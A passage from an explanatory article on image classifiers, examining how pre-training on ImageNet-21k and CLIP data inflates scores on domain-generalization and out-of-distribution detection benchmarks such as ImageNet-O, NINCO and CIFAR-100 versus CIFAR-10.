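| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse overall, so much of the best methods' lead over ordinary fine-tuning comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pre-training. MIRO and CLIPood are both designed to keep the network close to its pre-trained state. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pre-trained features and fail to learn new ones that generalize.

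The low scores in the second column are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the images that CLIP matches poorly also tend to be hard. Even after training on the test domain, accuracy was 15 points lower on them than on the others. CLIPood improved on CLIP before fine-tuning by 9.0 points on low-alignment images and 5.7 points on the others, so fine-tuning did help where pre-training had been weak.

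The gap between CLIPood and a model trained on the test domain is more informative. It is 6.3 points for high-alignment images and 18.7 for the rest. Much of both gaps comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. Without that dataset, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points, so CLIPood does nearly as well as a model trained on the test domain only when CLIP has already learned the images.

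Splitting the images by alignment barely changes the order of the best methods. CLIPood leads the combination of MIRO and weight averaging by 0.4 points on all images and ties with it on low-alignment ones. Changing the backbone can affect the order more. CORAL with a ResNet-50 beat ordinary training by 1.3 points in the old ranking, but with CLIP it scored 65.0%, half a point below ordinary training.

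*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored each dataset by how much its images and class names differ from ImageNet's. Accuracy tended to be lower on datasets with higher scores (r = −0.76). The image score alone had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = −0.10), while the class-name score had a correlation of −0.61, so the test may measure how well the model handles unfamiliar categories more than unfamiliar styles.

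In the unlearning experiment, the researchers made CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%, so it kept most of its ability to recognize sketches.

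## Does pre-training also distort tests of detecting unfamiliar classes?

The tests so far measure how well a model classifies unusual pictures of classes on its label list. In use, a classifier will also be given pictures of objects that are not on the list. ImageNet-1k has no class for fur seals, so an ImageNet-1k classifier will assign a picture of one to one of its 1,000 classes anyway, probably "sea lion". OOD detection is the task of identifying and rejecting such images. Pre-training causes a more direct problem here than in classification, because a class that the test counts as unknown may have been a labelled class in the pre-training set.

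### How to score a detector

A detector gives each image a familiarity score and rejects images that fall below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its top class. Another common one is the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's feature vector f(x) lies from the nearest class average μ, taking into account how the features usually vary (Σ is their covariance matrix):

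score(x) = −min over classes c of ½ (f(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Evaluators usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of a known class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image of an unknown class. Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 on three images of known classes, and 0.70 and 0.30 on two images of unknown ones. Pairing each known-class image with each unknown-class image gives six pairs. The known-class image has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

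Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportions of known and unknown images. Pinto and colleagues show how misleading this can be on ImageNet-O, where evaluators mix 2,000 unknown images with 10,000 known ones. The smallest BiT-M network had an AUPR of 23.3% when the task was to find the unknown images and 90.2% when it was to find the known ones. For ViT-L, the figures were 64.6% and 97.9%. The AUROC was the same for both tasks, at 65.2% for the BiT-M network and 90.6% for ViT-L.

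### ImageNet-O comes from ImageNet-21k

To make ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded the full ImageNet collection, which they call ImageNet-22K, and deleted the ImageNet-1k classes. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1k class, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. ImageNet-O's classes include verdigris, the green coating on old copper.

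BiT-M networks and ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k have therefore probably trained on most of these images, with the correct labels. The whole test comes from the pre-training collection, whereas for ordinary test sets, researchers found copies of only a small share of the images in the pre-training data.

Pinto and colleagues' AUROCs on ImageNet-O rose steeply with this pre-training:

| Network | Without ImageNet-21k | With ImageNet-21k | Gain (points) |
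|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 62.64% | 85.72% | 23.08 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 62.68% | 89.07% | 26.39 |
| Swin-B | 64.01% | 83.94% | 19.93 |

The same pre-training raised these networks' ImageNet accuracy by only about two points. The two columns use different scores, though. Pinto and colleagues used entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes, for the pre-trained networks and confidence for the others, because they found it worked best for those. That choice favors the networks without pre-training, so the difference in scores is unlikely to explain gains of 20 points or more.

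Exposure to the images can't be the whole explanation either. The smallest BiT-M network was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, yet its AUROC of 65.2% is hardly better than that of the networks without pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that training on the full collection would make the test trivial. But when they pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k, its AUPR rose only from 16.2% to 21.9%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A DeiT-B reached 24.8% without extra images. After fine-tuning, the network can no longer output the label "verdigris", so anything it learned about verdigris remains only in its features. The filter also puts ResNets at a disadvantage, as it does on ImageNet-A.

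That filter probably exaggerates the gains for the other networks, because those trained only on ImageNet-1k share some of the ResNet-50's confident mistakes and start from a low score.

ImageNet-O is still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a valuable benchmark, alongside NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated set of 31,807 images in 637 classes.

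### Known objects in the unknown images

The images in such a test must also contain no known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found ImageNet-1k objects in 59.5% of those from Places, a set of scenes, and in 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O. Sometimes an "unknown" class is a known one under another name, such as pickle and cucumber, and sometimes a known object is in the background. A strong classifier that recognises the oranges behind a flying fox will be confident, and the test will count its confidence as an error.

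These images also limit how high a meaningful score can be. If a fifth of ImageNet-O's images actually show known classes, a detector that treats them like other known images will rank them correctly only half the time, so its AUROC can be no higher than about 90%. Pinto and colleagues' best networks have already reached that level, so small differences between their scores are weak evidence of which one detects unfamiliar classes better.

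Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. Only one of the classes comes from ImageNet-21k, so networks pre-trained on that collection have probably not seen most of the images. With confidence as the score, ImageNet-21k pre-training raised ConvNeXt-B's AUROC on NINCO from 81.1% to 87.9%. This 6.8-point gain is less than a third of the gain on ImageNet-O, as one would expect if exposure to the images, the ResNet-50 filter or both had inflated the ImageNet-O gain.

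However, NINCO excludes only ImageNet-1k objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 55 of its 64 classes overlap with classes in ImageNet-21k. NINCO took 35 of its classes from a dataset called Species, whose makers had tried to choose species that ImageNet-21k lacks. Since only 9 NINCO classes don't overlap with ImageNet-21k, at least 26 of those 35 must.

Because of the overlap, we can check whether pre-training helps most with the classes it covered. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. The table shows their average results across seven network designs, each tested with and without ImageNet-21k pre-training. Lower numbers are better.

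| Score | Unknown classes | Accepted without ImageNet-21k | Accepted with ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 9 with no match in ImageNet-21k | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| Confidence | 55 with a match | 68.9% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 9 with no match | 61.7% | 40.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 55 with a match | 67.8% | 54.3% |

Pre-training helped about twice as much on the classes it had covered as on the others when confidence was the score, but it helped more on the others with the Mahalanobis score. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups overall, and caution that the groups differ in size and difficulty. The nine classes that pre-training hadn't covered are too few to settle the matter, but it reduced errors on them with both scores. Part of its benefit therefore doesn't depend on having learned the unknown class by name.

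A network can also recognize a class and still fail to reject it. The best detector in the study, a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with the Mahalanobis score, failed to reject 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals. A ViT that kept its ImageNet-21k outputs classified 92% of the same photographs as fur seals.

More pre-training data did not reliably improve detection. With confidence as the score, a ViT-B pre-trained with OpenAI's CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k accepted 64.9% of the unknown images, while the corresponding ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k accepted 51.9%. Adding an intermediate round of training on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet lowered the CLIP network's rate to 48.8%. The extra labelled classes may have helped because they included many of the test's unknown classes, or because learning from labels organises the features in a way that suits detection.

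### Small datasets as the known classes

Many detection papers use two sets of small images. The network learns the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and has to reject images of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, which include dogs, frogs, ships and trucks. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the best AUROC on this test from 85% to 96% by fine-tuning transformers that had been through ImageNet-21k pre-training. They compared several networks:

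| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M, ResNet-50 | 87.01% | 81.15% | 81.71% |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101x3 | 91.55% | 83.69% | 90.10% |
| MLP-Mixer-B (no convolution or self-attention) | 90.40% | 90.22% | 95.31% |
| ViT-B | 90.95% | 91.89% | 95.53% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned for fewer steps | 88.71% | 88.82% | 93.05% |
| ViT-B, pre-trained without labels (DINO) | 88.95% | 81.25% | 88.78% |

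ImageNet-21k also contains dogs, frogs, ships and trucks, so the "unknown" classes were hardly new to these networks. Fort and colleagues examine class overlap only between the two CIFAR sets. For example, CIFAR-10's automobiles include vans like those in CIFAR-100's bus class, and its trucks resemble CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. This overlap limits the score any detector can reach. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that overlap with ImageNet-21k might partly explain the advantage of pre-trained networks when the roles of the two CIFAR sets are reversed.

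The table doesn't show how large that part is. The smaller BiT-M network had the same pre-training set and did worse than the earlier record of 85%, so familiarity with the classes is not enough to beat that record. The networks in the last two rows have similar accuracy, but the one that learned from labels has a Mahalanobis AUROC 4.3 points higher. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) later reported a higher result, 98.3%, for a single ViT pre-trained by predicting hidden parts of images.

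Fort and colleagues also found that a little information about the unknown classes can improve detection. They added the ten CIFAR-10 classes as extra outputs and trained the new final layer on a few examples of each. They scored each image by the total probability of the 100 known classes. With one example per unknown class, the AUROC of their best network rose from 96.2% to 98.7%, and with ten it reached 99.5%. For CLIP, class names alone were enough to raise the AUROC, from 69.5% with just the CIFAR-100 names to 94.7% when the CIFAR-10 names were added. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k provides far more examples, but it gives the detector no information about which classes will later count as unknown.

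### When familiarity makes detection worse

In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this situation. They froze networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and trained a new final layer on a small dataset such as CIFAR-100. For the unknown images, they used either ImageNet's validation and test images, which resemble the pre-training data but are not part of it, or low-resolution images that look quite different.

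Familiarity from pre-training helped some networks and hurt others. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a small ViT pre-trained with labels had an AUROC of 75.2% on the low-resolution set iSUN and 89.5% on images from 30 ImageNet classes. The same design pre-trained without labels, using DINO, had 78.2% on iSUN but only 56.6% on the ImageNet images. The DINO network was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100, so weak classification does not explain its low score on the ImageNet images.

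Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. Pre-training with labels pulls images of the same class together, so an unknown class that appeared in the pre-training data forms a compact cluster away from the known ones. Pre-training without labels leaves images of one class scattered, and some land in regions that the new final layer assigns to a known class.

They found the same weakness in CLIP. The next table gives AUROCs for three ViT-Bs with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The first two test columns contain ImageNet classes, and the others contain photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist) and of scenes (Places and SUN).

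| Pre-training | ImageNet, 30 classes | ImageNet, 20 classes | iNaturalist | Places | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 93.42% | 95.08% | 84.78% | 81.75% | 81.91% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 68.04% | 69.90% | 71.66% | 61.41% | 61.09% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 73.54% | 79.04% | 80.06% | 73.34% | 73.05% |

The network pre-trained with labels did about 11 points better on average on the ImageNet classes than on the other photographs, compared with about four points and one point for the two CLIP models. We would expect this if pre-training on labels for the unknown classes had inflated the first network's scores. But when the known classes came from Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, CLIP also did clearly better on the ImageNet images, so some of the difference must come from how hard the test images are.

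As a remedy, Miyai and colleagues ignored the new final layer and measured the distance from each test image to its k-th nearest neighbour among the known training images:

score(x) = −‖z − z_k‖

where z and z_k are the two images' feature vectors, scaled to length 1. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, this raised DINO's AUROC on the 30 ImageNet classes from 56.6% to 100%. Such a perfect score is suspicious. CIFAR images are tiny and look blurred when enlarged, so the detector may have separated blurred images from sharp ones instead of known classes from unknown ones. With Caltech-101, where both sets contain ordinary photographs, DINO's AUROC on the 20 ImageNet classes rose from 94.7% to 97.9%, a smaller but more believable improvement.

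Miyai and colleagues also note that few networks pre-trained without labels on ImageNet-21k are public. Fort and colleagues describe their DINO network as one of these, but it may have been pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k. If so, the 4.3-point gap in the earlier table reflects a difference in data as well as in labels.

### Keeping the architecture and data constant

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, avoided the problem by excluding larger pre-training sets. They tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet "to avoid OOD contaminations" and differing only in training method. They don't specify the version of ImageNet, but the benchmark they follow and the baseline accuracy of 76.19% suggest it was ImageNet-1k.

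Averaged over all methods and eight test sets, detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to that baseline (rank correlation 0.38) and then declined slightly (−0.08). Training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending two images into one, can therefore make unknown classes harder to detect. This matters for the pre-trained models too. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally detected unknown classes better when confidence was the score, but those networks also differed in architecture and training set. Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that higher accuracy alone would not have improved detection.

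ImageNet objects in the test images could explain part of the decline, because they penalise the more accurate networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found such objects in 41.6% of their sample from SSB-Hard, one of the eight test sets. But Krumpl and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on handwritten digits and synthetic images, which contain no ImageNet objects. Their study can't show what pre-training adds, since every network had the same training data. But it shows that training recipes can affect detection, so the gains in Pinto and colleagues' comparison may not come from the extra images alone.

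### May a detector use what it has learned?

One can object that none of this is a distortion. A company that installs a detector wants it to reject irrelevant images, whether or not the network learned about fur seals in pre-training. People also benefit from prior exposure. One of the researchers behind the CIFAR experiments sorted the two sets by hand and reached an AUROC of about 96%, relying on a lifetime's familiarity with dogs and trucks. Fort and colleagues recommend adding newly found outliers to the training data so that the model will catch similar ones later. Miyai and colleagues argue that familiar inputs belong in the test because web applications will receive many images like those used in pre-training, some from malicious users.

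The objection is sound for a user who expects mostly familiar kinds of images. But it doesn't justify treating the score as evidence that the model will notice something new, such as a product that didn't exist when its developers collected the data. The right protocol depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how the model handles familiar kinds of images or whether it will notice new ones.

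| Training data | Unknown classes in the test | Question |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | Anything outside ImageNet-1k | Can this architecture or detection method reject classes that the network has never seen? |
| A larger pre-training set | Classes from that set | Will the finished model reject familiar things that don't belong to its task? |
| A larger pre-training set | Classes absent from that set | Will the finished model reject things that are new to it? |
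| Any, plus examples of the unknown classes | The same classes | Will the model reject unwanted classes that its users can list in advance? |

ConvNeXt-B's 62.64% on ImageNet-O is a valid answer to the question in the first row, and its 85.72% is a valid answer to the one in the second. But the difference between them does not measure how much pre-training improves a network's ability to detect unfamiliar classes.

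The question in the third row is the hardest to test. The nine NINCO classes with no match in ImageNet-21k come closest to testing it. For CLIP, nobody has a complete list of what the training images show. With ImageNet-21k, researchers could control which classes a model sees by pre-training one ConvNeXt-B on the whole collection and another on the same number of images without ImageNet-O's classes. The difference between the two models' results on ImageNet-O would show how much of the 23-point gain comes from pre-training on those classes.
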